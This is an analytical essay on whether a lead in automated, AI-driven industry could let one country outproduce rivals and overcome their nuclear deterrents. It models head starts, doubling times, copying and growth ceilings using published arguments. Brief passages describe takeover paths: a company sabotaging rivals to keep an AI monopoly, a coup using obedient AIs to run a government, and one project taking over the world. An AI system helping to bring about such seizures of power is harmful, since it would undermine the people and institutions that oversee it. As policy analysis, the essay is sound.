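# Lead time and growth rates in the claim that AI-driven industry would give a decisive advantage over nuclear-armed rivals

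## The claim that a production lead would overcome nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s despite wide gaps in wealth; the Soviet Union deterred the United States with a much smaller economy. Some writers on advanced AI argue that automated industry would end this. They say the first country whose machines can build and run more machines without human labour would outproduce all others by so much that it could overcome a rival's nuclear arsenal with interceptors, drones and sensors in numbers that no country can afford today. Whether they are right depends on how fast automated industry doubles its output, how long the leader stays ahead, how quickly rivals copy it, and how much more it costs to stop a warhead than to add one.

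Specialists have not settled whether a production lead would overcome nuclear weapons. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of commissioned papers, discusses whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do) would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) place the claim within a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise its opponents. They contrast this with a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone such a military advantage.

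### What a nuclear deterrent consists of

A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, made the idea central in the late 1950s in a paper for RAND. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* objected to counting bombers and rockets, because one obsolete bomb delivered by surprise might destroy many modern jets and missiles. An arsenal that matches the enemy's in numbers may therefore deter nobody. Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, turned the idea into a planning standard. According to the US Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, he wanted an unmistakable ability to destroy the attacker "as a viable society", and judged American forces more than adequate for that even after a surprise Soviet first strike.

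So the figure to watch is the number of warheads that would arrive, which is a product of three terms:

warheads arriving = N × s × p

Here N is the number of warheads the defender owns, s is the share that survives the first strike and gets launched, and p is the share of those that gets past the attacker's defences. Suppose the defender has 1,000 warheads. If the attacker destroys 90% of them before launch and intercepts 90% of the rest, ten arrive. A production lead helps the attacker only if it lowers s or p, and the defender can act to raise all three terms, most simply by building more warheads.

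How many warheads must get through to deter an attack is a political judgement. McNamara's standard was the destruction of a society. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024), a paper on the race to build superhuman AI, sets a far lower threshold. It argues that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but is not willing to risk losing one major city to do so. On that view, the ten warheads that get through in the example would fully deter the attacker, even though it has stopped 99% of the arsenal.

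An attacker also has to succeed at several very different tasks at once. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six. The attacker must prevent the defender from launching on warning, while the incoming missiles are still in flight. It must find and sink the submarines, find the truck-mounted launchers, and hit the hardened silos almost directly. It must intercept whatever survives, and its leaders must overcome their own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale contends that none of this is physically impossible and that the real barrier has been the cost of doing it at scale. The argument from production depends on that claim. If the barrier is money and manufacturing capacity, a country with vastly more of both might overcome it.

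### The argument as its proponents make it

The best-known statement comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from research. Superintelligence, or AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, and he expects them to get through a century of military technology in less than a decade. He gauges the worth of such a gap by the 1991 Gulf War, which he uses to illustrate a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. A US-led coalition no larger than the Iraqi army won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence, he argues, could be just as decisive. (Iraq had no nuclear weapons,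 though, so the war is good evidence about armies in the field and only loosely relevant to a deterrent.)

Aschenbrenner's second source of advantage is production. Once robots can do physical work, he expects an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines and physical output compounds rapidly. He thinks growth could plausibly reach "the 10s of percent a year", so that within at most a decade the leaders' GDP would dwarf everyone else's, and robot factories could make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. In his account, better sensors would find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate its territory and sabotage its nuclear forces. The factories would supply thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He concludes that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance",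 with no significant casualties on the leader's side.

His evidence that defences can get this good is thin. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with some 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99%. On those figures, about three got through. That is a great success against conventional warheads, but three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

The chapter also uses two time scales. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but he makes this depend on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress compounds. The weapons he has in mind are hacking that shuts down older militaries, limited drone swarms that threaten leaders, and new bioweapons. Factories play little part in this argument, so it is not quite a claim that a few months' lead in robot factories would be decisive. The industrial claim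 needs years, because an economy that grows 30% a year takes more than two and a half years to double, and a few months' head start is a small fraction of one doubling.

He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions" that might slow things down, and he thinks China could compete. When he wrote, China could already make adequate AI chips, and in the preceding decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought security at American AI laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished models. Unless security improved, the lead might be gone before industry had doubled once.

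Carl Shulman, a researcher with considerable influence on how AI company leaders picture the future, gives production a much larger role. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a machine economy that copies all its components every few months. 80,000 Hours notes in its summary that this estimate may be conservative, because some organisms copy themselves in days. A country that holds back would then face rivals with economies 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times the size of its own. If "every few months" means every three, output grows by a factor of 16 in a year, compared with 1.3 if Aschenbrenner's figure is read as 30%. Shulman and Aschenbrenner are two of the main proponents of the same conclusion, but their doubling times differ by a factor of about ten, so a six-month lead would give very different advantages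 on their two views.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to cut the cost of military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s without robot factories, by taking over the design, analysis, compliance and management that make up much of the price of aerospace hardware. That would make an interceptor cheaper than the missile it stops. His figures for two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, support a smaller saving. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales take 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated all of these costs, 31% to 51% of the spending would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from assembly, testing, materials and bought-in parts. Pimpale argues that parts can get cheaper too. For example, a star tracker, which measures a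 satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 and may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. The point is reasonable, but this is only one example.

### What would count as decisive

The end state is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). EA Forum's reference page *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that it depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, according to the page, because the dominant power may need to be safe from present and future attack. Nuclear-armed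 states can already destroy one another, but none dominates because none is safe from the others.

A production lead could therefore bring a great deal of power and still fall short of Bostrom's definition. Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe such a case in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. Nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are existential, which is why the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A country far ahead in AI might win one proxy war after another while its rivals' arsenals stayed intact. If another country won the AI race, the United States would lose "the power to police the globe" but could still defend its own territory. Evidence that an AI leader would crush its rivals in conventional war supports this weaker outcome, but showing that its lead meets Bostrom's definition takes a separate argument about warheads.

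### The premises, and what bears on each

Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for a decisive military advantage: a leap in capability too sudden for other states to match, and the ability to undermine nuclear deterrents. In the version of the claim where the advantage comes from production, these conditions break down into five premises.

1. Machines can take over nearly all the labour of industry, including the work of making more machines. Engineering studies and present-day measurements of robots and factories bear on this. Growth models mostly take it as given.

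2. Automated industry then doubles quickly. Engineers can estimate how long a set of factories needs to produce the equivalent of itself, economists can model the growth that results, and history supplies the fastest expansions on record. Shulman points to large firms that grew by 30% to 50% a year and to American arms production in the Second World War. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was unsure how far the firms count, because they could draw on workers whom the rest of the economy had already trained.

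3. The leader keeps its lead for several doublings. Algebra gives the output ratio (the leader's output divided by the follower's at the same moment) that a head start produces, and simulations can add rivalry and copying. The diffusion lag, or the time a follower takes to put the leader's technology to comparable use, is a matter for history, and measurements of today's gaps in AI and manufacturing give the starting position. Forethought considers copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the same essay, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks would dry up once AIs had replaced the human researchers who can talk or spy, so that a head start of years would certainly be enough and one of months might be.

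4. The leader turns its output into deployed weapons in time. The record of mobilisations and weapons programmes is the natural evidence, together with strategic analysis of what a threatened rival might do meanwhile, up to sabotage and preventive attack. In a longer companion piece, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates two to five years from a sufficient AI lead to a usable capability. He also accepts that beyond some point better AI would stop speeding up development, because people can run physical experiments only so fast.

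5. Those weapons cost little enough to cancel the rival's forces. Cost studies of missile defence and submarine detection bear on this, and the Cold War precedent is discouraging. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, considered a programme to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible attack, however the Soviets changed their forces in response. He called it "certain to be very expensive".

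These premises can partly make up for one another. Faster doubling makes a shorter lead sufficient, and cheaper interceptors reduce the surplus of output that the leader needs. Weakness in the premise about cost is the hardest to make up for, because part of the obstacle may be physical. Goldstein and Salib note that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, travels through churning seawater. More money may help if sensors that can follow a submarine are too expensive, but not if no sensor can do it at all.

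Critics of the claim expect rivals to respond. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI's military benefits arrive gradually, other states can pursue their own projects and keep rough parity. Rivals can also copy or steal what the leader has invented. A nuclear-armed follower does not need to match the leader's industrial output, because it needs only enough additional warheads, decoys, tunnels and launchers to ensure that more warheads get through than its enemy will tolerate. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), McNamara faced this problem in the 1960s, when the more the United States spent on limiting the damage from a Soviet attack, the more targets it could expect the Soviet Union to add. Goldstein and Salib describe cruder responses, including delegating launch authority to more people, "dead hand" systems that fire automatically, and a hidden stockpile that a losing state could detonate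 on its own soil to trigger a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. They regard such measures as extraordinarily dangerous but plausible for a government that feared subjugation. Pimpale himself grants that ensuring retaliation tends to be much easier than defending against it. His case depends on the leader's stronger AI finding an answer to each new countermeasure faster than the follower can field the next one.

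## How a head start turns into an output ratio

Proponents describe the advantage as a multiple of a rival's output. The size of that multiple depends on the length of the head start and the doubling time.

### Two economies that double at the same rate

Suppose two countries automate their industry in the same way, and the leader starts T years before the follower. Each country's output doubles every D years from the day it starts. The output ratio R then follows in three steps.

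1. After t years the leader produces A × 2^(t/D), where A is its output on the day it started.
2. The follower has been growing for only t − T years, so it produces B × 2^((t − T)/D), where B is its output on its own starting day.
3. Dividing the leader's output by the follower's removes t altogether:

R = S × 2^(T/D)

Here S is A/B, the ratio of the two starting sizes. If the countries start equal, S is 1 and the output ratio depends only on the lead and the doubling time. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that "a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production". The economy he describes doubles about once a year, a figure he gets from US tables of what each industry buys from every other. The table gives the ratio for other leads and doubling times, with S equal to 1.

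| Lead | D = 2.6 years (30% growth a year) | D = 1 year | D = 3 months | D = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.07 | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.14 | 1.41 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 24 months | 1.69 | 4 | 256 | about 17 million |

Reaching the bottom right-hand figure would take 24 monthly doublings in a row. Some physical limit would almost certainly stop the leader first, so the figure is not a forecast.

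Because t cancels out, the ratio rises only while the leader is growing alone and stays constant once the follower starts. The absolute gap keeps widening. With a two-year lead and yearly doubling, the leader produces 4 units when the follower produces 1, a gap of 3. Eight years later the leader produces 1,024 and the follower 256, so the gap is 768 but the ratio is still 4.

Whether the leader's absolute output or its output ratio matters for nuclear deterrence depends on whether the follower expands its arsenal as its economy grows. If the arsenal stays the same size, the leader's absolute output will eventually pay for any defence that money can buy. If the follower builds warheads in proportion to its economy, only the ratio helps the leader. Suppose that stopping a warhead costs four times as much as adding one. A leader with four times the follower's output must then spend the same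 share of its output on defence as the follower spends on warheads, however rich both become.

### Counting the lead in doublings

The lead enters the formula only through T/D, the number of doublings that fit into it, so doublings are a better unit than months for measuring it. If both sides start with the same output, a tenfold ratio takes a lead of 3.3 doublings, a hundredfold ratio 6.6 and a thousandfold ratio 10. Ten doublings take ten years if output doubles every year, or ten months if it doubles every month.

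An example from Forethought shows how much the value of a head start depends on how fast capital doubles. Suppose one company has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has. If it doubles once a year, the company ends up with about $1.7 trillion. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year right after AGI, and it bet against monthly doubling at that stage. In a later note in the same essay, it considers faster doubling more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software comes first.

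The doubling time also depends on how much of its output a country reinvests in growth. In a toy case from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), automated factories could double their number every two years if they built only factories. If only 75% of them built factories, their number would grow by a factor of 1.75 in two years and take about 2.5 years to double. Binder likewise estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months instead of every 12.

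This matters because two rivals may reinvest different shares of their output. Suppose the leader has a two-year head start but reinvests half its output, while the follower reinvests everything and doubles yearly. On Binder's figures, the leader is 2.3 times the follower's size when the follower begins. The follower draws level three years later and then pulls ahead. A lasting difference in growth rates will eventually outweigh any head start, because it compounds while the head start multiplies output only once.

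A delay changes the output ratio only if it affects the two countries unequally. Binder says that a few years of slow adoption are a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, which is fair if the question is when the explosion happens. But a delay that affects only the leader shortens its lead by the full length of the delay. If safety rules or planning disputes hold up the leader's factories for two years and the follower's for none, Binder's two-year head start is gone.

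### A rival that never automates, or starts out larger

The largest ratios come from comparing an automated economy with one that never automates. The follower keeps its old growth rate g, and the lead gets a year longer every year. The ratio is S × 2^(t/D) / (1 + g)^t, which rises for as long as the leader keeps growing. With yearly doubling against 3% growth, the ratio passes 700 after ten years.

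Aschenbrenner's claim that the leaders' GDP would dwarf everyone else's within a decade seems to need a comparison of this kind. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he suggests growth of "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Over ten years, output grows by a factor of 13.8 at 30% a year and by a factor of 1.34 at 3%, a ratio of about 10.

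But if the follower also reaches 30% growth, one year after the leader, the ratio is 1.3, and after ten years it is still 1.3. A two-year lead gives 1.69. To be ten times as large as a rival that grows at the same 30%, the leader would need a head start of almost nine years. Growth of 30% a year therefore cannot by itself support the claim in *Situational Awareness* that a couple of years' lead would bring complete dominance. The upper end of Aschenbrenner's range does much better: with two doublings a year, a two-year lead gives a ratio of 16. (The output ratio leaves out the better weapons on which he also relies.)

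Lower growth estimates shrink the advantage in both comparisons. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Aschenbrenner's 30% growth rate with a scenario based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which full automation takes 20 years and raises growth from about 2% a year to 18%. If one country grows at 18% for ten years while the other grows at 2%, the output ratio is about 4. If both grow at 18% and one is a year behind, the ratio is 1.18.

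Binder's argument suggests that a nuclear-armed rival would automate too. He thinks a country that gave up the technology would see others build a vastly larger industrial base and would always be tempted to join in. The case in which the rival never automates is therefore best read as a warning about staying out. When both countries want the technology, the relevant output ratio is the one that assumes the rival automates after a lag.

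The follower may also be the larger country. If the leader starts with half the follower's industrial output, S is 0.5, and the leader needs one doubling to draw level. If output doubles yearly, a six-month lead would give it 71% of the follower's output, and a two-year lead would give it twice the follower's output. If it starts with a quarter of the follower's output, a two-year lead only brings it level. Starting size matters most when the lead is short. With yearly doubling, a six-month lead is cancelled if the follower starts with 1.4 times the leader's capacity.

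S should compare the sizes of the industries that each country can turn to making machines. GDP is a poor substitute because it includes many services that help little in building a robot factory. Each country's size is taken on its own starting day, so a follower that builds power stations and conventional factories while it waits lowers S before it has automated anything.

### Growth that speeds up

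The calculation so far assumes a constant doubling time, but a more general rule also covers doubling times that change. If both sides start equal and follow the same growth path, a follower T years behind has the output the leader had T years ago. The ratio of their outputs is therefore the factor by which the leader has grown over the last T years.

A lead gives a smaller advantage at the beginning, when growth is slower. Binder expects output to take longer than a year to double at first, because an economy that has just acquired AGI has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In his model of the build-out, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Six years in, the leader generates four times its original electricity, and a follower two years behind generates twice its own. The two-year lead has produced a ratio of 2, which will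 rise to 4 only if both countries later reach yearly doubling.

If growth goes on accelerating, the lead becomes worth more and more. The standard example is hyperbolic growth, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Forethought uses such a curve in arguing that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. As t approaches 1/(kY₀), the denominator approaches zero and output heads for infinity. Call the time left before that date τ. The equation then simplifies to Y = 1/(kτ), so output doubles whenever half the remaining time has passed. A follower on the same curve, T years behind, has τ + T left, and its output is 1/(k(τ + T)). Dividing gives

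R = 1 + T/τ

With a six-month lead, the leader's output is 1.1 times the follower's when the leader has five years left, 1.5 times with one year left, 2 times with six months left and 7 times with one month left. The lead stays at six months throughout, but the ratio rises because more growth happens in those six months.

Economic theory gives reasons to take such curves seriously. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives hyperbolic growth for an economy in which doubling every input more than doubles output and reinvestment can expand every input. Labour has never met the second condition because workers can't be manufactured, but AI might change this. The same reasoning implies that if reinvestment can no longer expand some necessary input, growth can fall from faster than exponential to slower than exponential.

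No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the curve must stop holding at some point before the divergence date. A short lead produces a large output ratio only if the curve still holds very close to that date. A six-month lead gives a ratio of 100 only when the leader is within two days of the date and its economy is doubling in less than a day. For a ratio of 10, the leader must be 20 days away, with its economy doubling every ten days.

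Suppose instead that machinery can never double faster than once a month. The hyperbolic curve reaches that speed when τ is two months, and a leader six months ahead then has 1 + 6/2, or 4, times the follower's output. If monthly doubling continues, the ratio climbs for another six months, until the follower is also doubling monthly, and stops at 64, the same as the table's figure for steady monthly doubling. The final ratio therefore depends on the fastest doubling time that industry can keep up for at least as long as the lead.

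### Growth that runs into a ceiling

Limits on land, energy or raw materials may eventually stop the leader's growth. With a two-year lead, yearly doubling, and a ceiling for each country of about 1,000 times its starting output, the leader reaches its ceiling in year ten. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is 4 until then, 2 in year eleven, and 1 in year twelve, when the follower reaches its ceiling too. In general, the advantage from a lead of T years disappears within T years after the leader stops growing, and the output ratio then equals the ratio between the two ceilings.

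Forethought makes the same point about technology. A country with 90% of world GDP would lose its dominance once it reached the limits of what technology can do, because other countries would catch up. It could avoid this by using its temporary advantage to seize new resources, such as those in space, which would raise its maximum possible output above everyone else's.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a very high plateau because so much energy and material is unused today. If output doubles at a steady rate, a higher plateau only gives the leader more time to use its advantage, without increasing the output ratio. If growth is accelerating, a higher plateau also leaves room for shorter doubling times, so the ratio can rise further before it falls.

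A limit may slow growth without stopping it. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would, at today's costs, double closer to every two years than every year. If the leader makes that switch first, its growth slows while the follower is still doubling yearly, and over the next two years an output ratio of 4 falls to 2. But if both countries draw a resource from one world supply, such as cheap oil, the leader might use it up and leave the follower to grow more slowly from the start.

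### Copying

The remaining possibility is that the follower learns from the leader. It is easiest to work with the natural logarithm of the output ratio, g = ln R, because equal percentage gains then add up. Suppose that without copying the leader would gain on the follower at a rate p per year, and that copying closes a fraction of the existing gap at a rate d per year. Then

dg/dt = p − d × g

A larger gap leaves more to copy, so a small gap widens and a large one shrinks until the leader's gain equals the loss from copying. This happens at g = p/d, so the output ratio settles at e^(p/d).

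Suppose p is 0.35, so that without copying the ratio would rise by about 42% a year. If copying alone would halve an existing gap in five years, d is 0.139, p/d is 2.5, and the ratio settles at about 12. If copying would halve the gap in one year, with p unchanged, d is 0.69 and the ratio settles at about 1.7. A leader with 12 times its rival's output might be able to afford a very wasteful defence, but a leader with 1.7 times probably could not.

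Even the larger figure takes years to reach. Starting from equality, with a half-life of five years, the ratio is 3.5 after five years and 6.6 after ten. It gets there only if the leader keeps gaining at the same rate throughout. Without new gains, a ratio of 4 falls to 2 after one half-life and to 1.4 after two. Being first is enough to keep the ratio up if rivals don't copy the leader, but if they do, the leader has to keep finding new advantages.

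The closing rate, like the doubling time and the lead, is an input to the calculation of the output ratio, and existing models mostly assume its value. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), describes the technology gap between two blocs using an equation with these two terms, plus one for learning from deployment. A closing rate of 0.14 a year, which corresponds to the five-year half-life above, is near the middle of the closing rates the report uses, and it rests partly on the convention that research loses about 15% of its value a year. The report's fastest rate is 0.30, a half-life of 2.3 years, which would give a ratio of 3.2 with p at 0.35. The one-year half-life is faster than anything in the report's range.

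Sytsma also allows the leader much larger gains. An advantage of 1.0 a year for 24 months would make its technology about 7 times as good as the follower's if nothing leaked. By the same equation, copying with a five-year half-life would reduce that to 5.7, and with a one-year half-life to about 3. In other cases Sytsma considers, a larger technology gap makes the gap grow faster, so d is in effect negative and the ratio never settles. Sytsma adds in a footnote that if catching up gets easier as the gap grows, the gap would become very large but remain finite.

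Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar algebra to AI capability and distinguishes three meanings of "lead". The capability gap is the distance between the two countries on some scale. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. With steady growth and no copying, the calendar lag and the catch-up time are equal, as in the ceiling example. With copying, the catch-up time is longer, because the follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy. If copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, a six-month lag means a catch-up time of about twelve months. Gan fitted the copying rate to the lag and catch-up times in another group's scenario, so it is not a measurement.

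Both models describe technology, and their results apply only partly to factories, because a follower can copy designs much faster than it can acquire machines. Copying can therefore stop an industrial gap from widening much more easily than it can close one. A follower that stole every blueprint could match the leader's doubling time, and p would fall to zero. But it would still be growing from a smaller stock of machines, so the ratio would stay the same unless it could also import machines, reinvest more of its output, or build its first factories to the leader's latest designs.

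## The argument that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether a country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could, but only with a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

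### A larger economy on an accelerating path

Davidson's argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises, and which becomes possible once an economy can manufacture its own labour. Davidson had argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that world output grew faster and faster over the last 10,000 years because rising output increased the number of workers as well as the stocks of capital and technology. That changed when people in richer countries began having fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. Machines that replace workers would restore the earlier feedback. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

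In his example, the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's. At today's growth of 3% a year, the follower needs 14 years to reach the leader's present size, so it is 14 years behind on the same path. If output eventually doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, which is over 99% of their combined output. By the rule for accelerating growth, the ratio reaches 128 only after the leader has doubled its output every two years for 14 years.

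These 14 years come from the difference in size between the two economies, not from who gets advanced AI first. They matter only if each country's growth rate depends on its own output. If AI reached both countries in the same year and sped up their growth equally, the larger economy would stay 50% larger.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. Countries that trade heavily grow as one economy, so the outcome depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone gets advanced AI at once, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the rest and still outgrow them.

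He thinks AI itself might lift the leader past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the United States grew eightfold relative to everyone else, its share would rise from a quarter to about 70%. If China did so instead, its share would rise from a fifth to two thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, because its rise took four centuries and still left it far short of half of world output.

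An alliance could reach the threshold sooner. Davidson's rounded shares for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5% of world output. But at 3% growth, the rest of the world would match the bloc's current output in only about eight months. To reach 99% of world output within that time, the bloc would have to double its output about every five weeks. A bloc with 60% would only need to double its output every two years, as in Davidson's example.

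The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Making advanced chips, for example, requires machines from the Dutch company ASML and many other steps carried out by firms in different countries. Davidson replies that a leader with over half of world output could withstand the loss of output from cutting off trade. Even if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have over half of what remained, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a favourable deal.

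His reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If the leader starts with 60% of their combined output, and a sudden break cuts its output to a third of what it was and the others' to a half, the two sides end up equal and the leader has given up its advantage.

### Why copying is the hardest objection to answer

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that technology spreads. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods of the 20th century. He also gives recent examples from AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, by itself made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to its AI, rivals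 can also train their own models on the output.

The leading country could try to guard its technology more closely, but its own companies would have reasons to resist. When an American firm sells a new technology to a foreign one, both firms profit. But the foreign firm's country also learns how the technology works, which reduces America's share of future world output. The American firm doesn't bear that loss, so the government would have to block sales that make both the firm and the country richer in the short run. It would also have to stop spies and hackers, and find a way to prevent anyone abroad from buying a robot and taking it apart.

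Selling AI services abroad would make it even harder for the leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines that the United States is far ahead in AGI and so has abundant cognitive labour. To turn that into goods, AI companies need factories, manual workers and raw materials, most of which are in other countries, so they would compete to sell their services there. For example, American AI would tell German workers how to use existing German machines to build better robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany too. Competition between AI companies might leave German firms with most of the profit. If Washington banned the sales, its companies would lose revenue and Chinese ones might take their customers. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

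The location of factories matters for deterrence because a government can commandeer any factory on its own soil, whoever owns it. But a leader that wants to overcome the Russian or Chinese arsenal can let allies such as Germany, which has no nuclear weapons, build robots, provided that it keeps the technology from its rivals. Davidson thinks the most likely way for a leader to outgrow others is for the United States and its allies to extend today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. They would then have to guard factories across the alliance. He also considers a coup in which a small group uses obedient AIs to run the government and block any trade that spreads technology.

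His last objection is that the first bloc would set a precedent for splitting again. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of world output can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that they might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He is more persuaded by two other replies, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. The reply about governments doesn't apply to an alliance of sovereign states, though, and an alliance with 50.5% of world output could lose its majority if even one member left.

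### Resources in space

Davidson suggests that a leading country could keep its advantage after technology stops improving by seizing resources in space, above all the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. If raw materials didn't run short, a country that used all of the sun's energy could raise its output a billionfold, which is about 30 doublings.

How much this would help depends on how countries divide up the solar system. If each takes a share equal to its share of world output, a country with 90% of output would keep that share permanently, but one with 60% would not increase its lead. To go from 60% to over 90%, a country would need a first-mover advantage, such as the ability to exclude later arrivals. Davidson finds that plausible but leaves the question open. Other countries might foresee that they would be dominated and refuse to let the leader take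 everything, unless it could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

### Whether a single company could do it

In Davidson's most extreme case, a company turns $1 trillion of capital into $512 trillion by doubling it every month for nine months. The company first gains a monopoly on the best AI by automating AI research before anyone else. It might then keep the monopoly by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules, or sabotaging its rivals.

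The leading country would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour but very few of its machines. The rest of the world owns $400 trillion of capital, and buying that much at $1 trillion a year would take 400 years. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country would have to build capital that copies itself about once a month.

The nine months are a deadline because Davidson expects manufacturers to improve their machines partly through the experience of building them. Suppose the rest of the world gets equally good AI while it still has more capital than the company. In its next doubling it will build more machines than the company has ever built, and so learn more. Its capital will then be both larger and faster-growing, and the company will never catch up. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay, Davidson sketches an equation for this race:

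g = (K^a × C^b)^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of the technology for making physical capital, K is the capital a side produces, C is its cognitive labour and A is its current level of technology. The exponents a and b add up to 1 and set the relative weight of experience and intelligence. The exponent λ allows for the benefit of doing research in sequence, and β for ideas getting harder to find. If b is large, much smarter AI can make up for having built fewer machines, so missing the deadline matters less.

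Davidson has since decided that he should have started the clock later, at the end of the software intelligence explosion, because the company would by then have better AI and more experience with robots. One commenter noted that the doublings needn't all take a month. If the doubling time halves every three doublings, the first can take about 2.4 months and nine will still fit into nine months, with the capital doubling every nine days by the end.

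Davidson came to think that $1 trillion was too much for the company to have spent by then and that nine months was a generous lead. He now finds it more plausible that the company would have a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and an initial doubling time of one month, with doubling getting faster after that. If its capital kept doubling every month, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, 4% of the $400 trillion that everyone else has. If its doubling time instead halved every three doublings, it would pass everyone else in about four months, but its capital would by then be doubling every two or three days. He would still bet against the company, though with less confidence than before.

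### Whether a lead of months is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is more confident that a short lead would be decisive. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took such gradual progress to mean that no single project could get far ahead. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that one project would still be able to take over the world.

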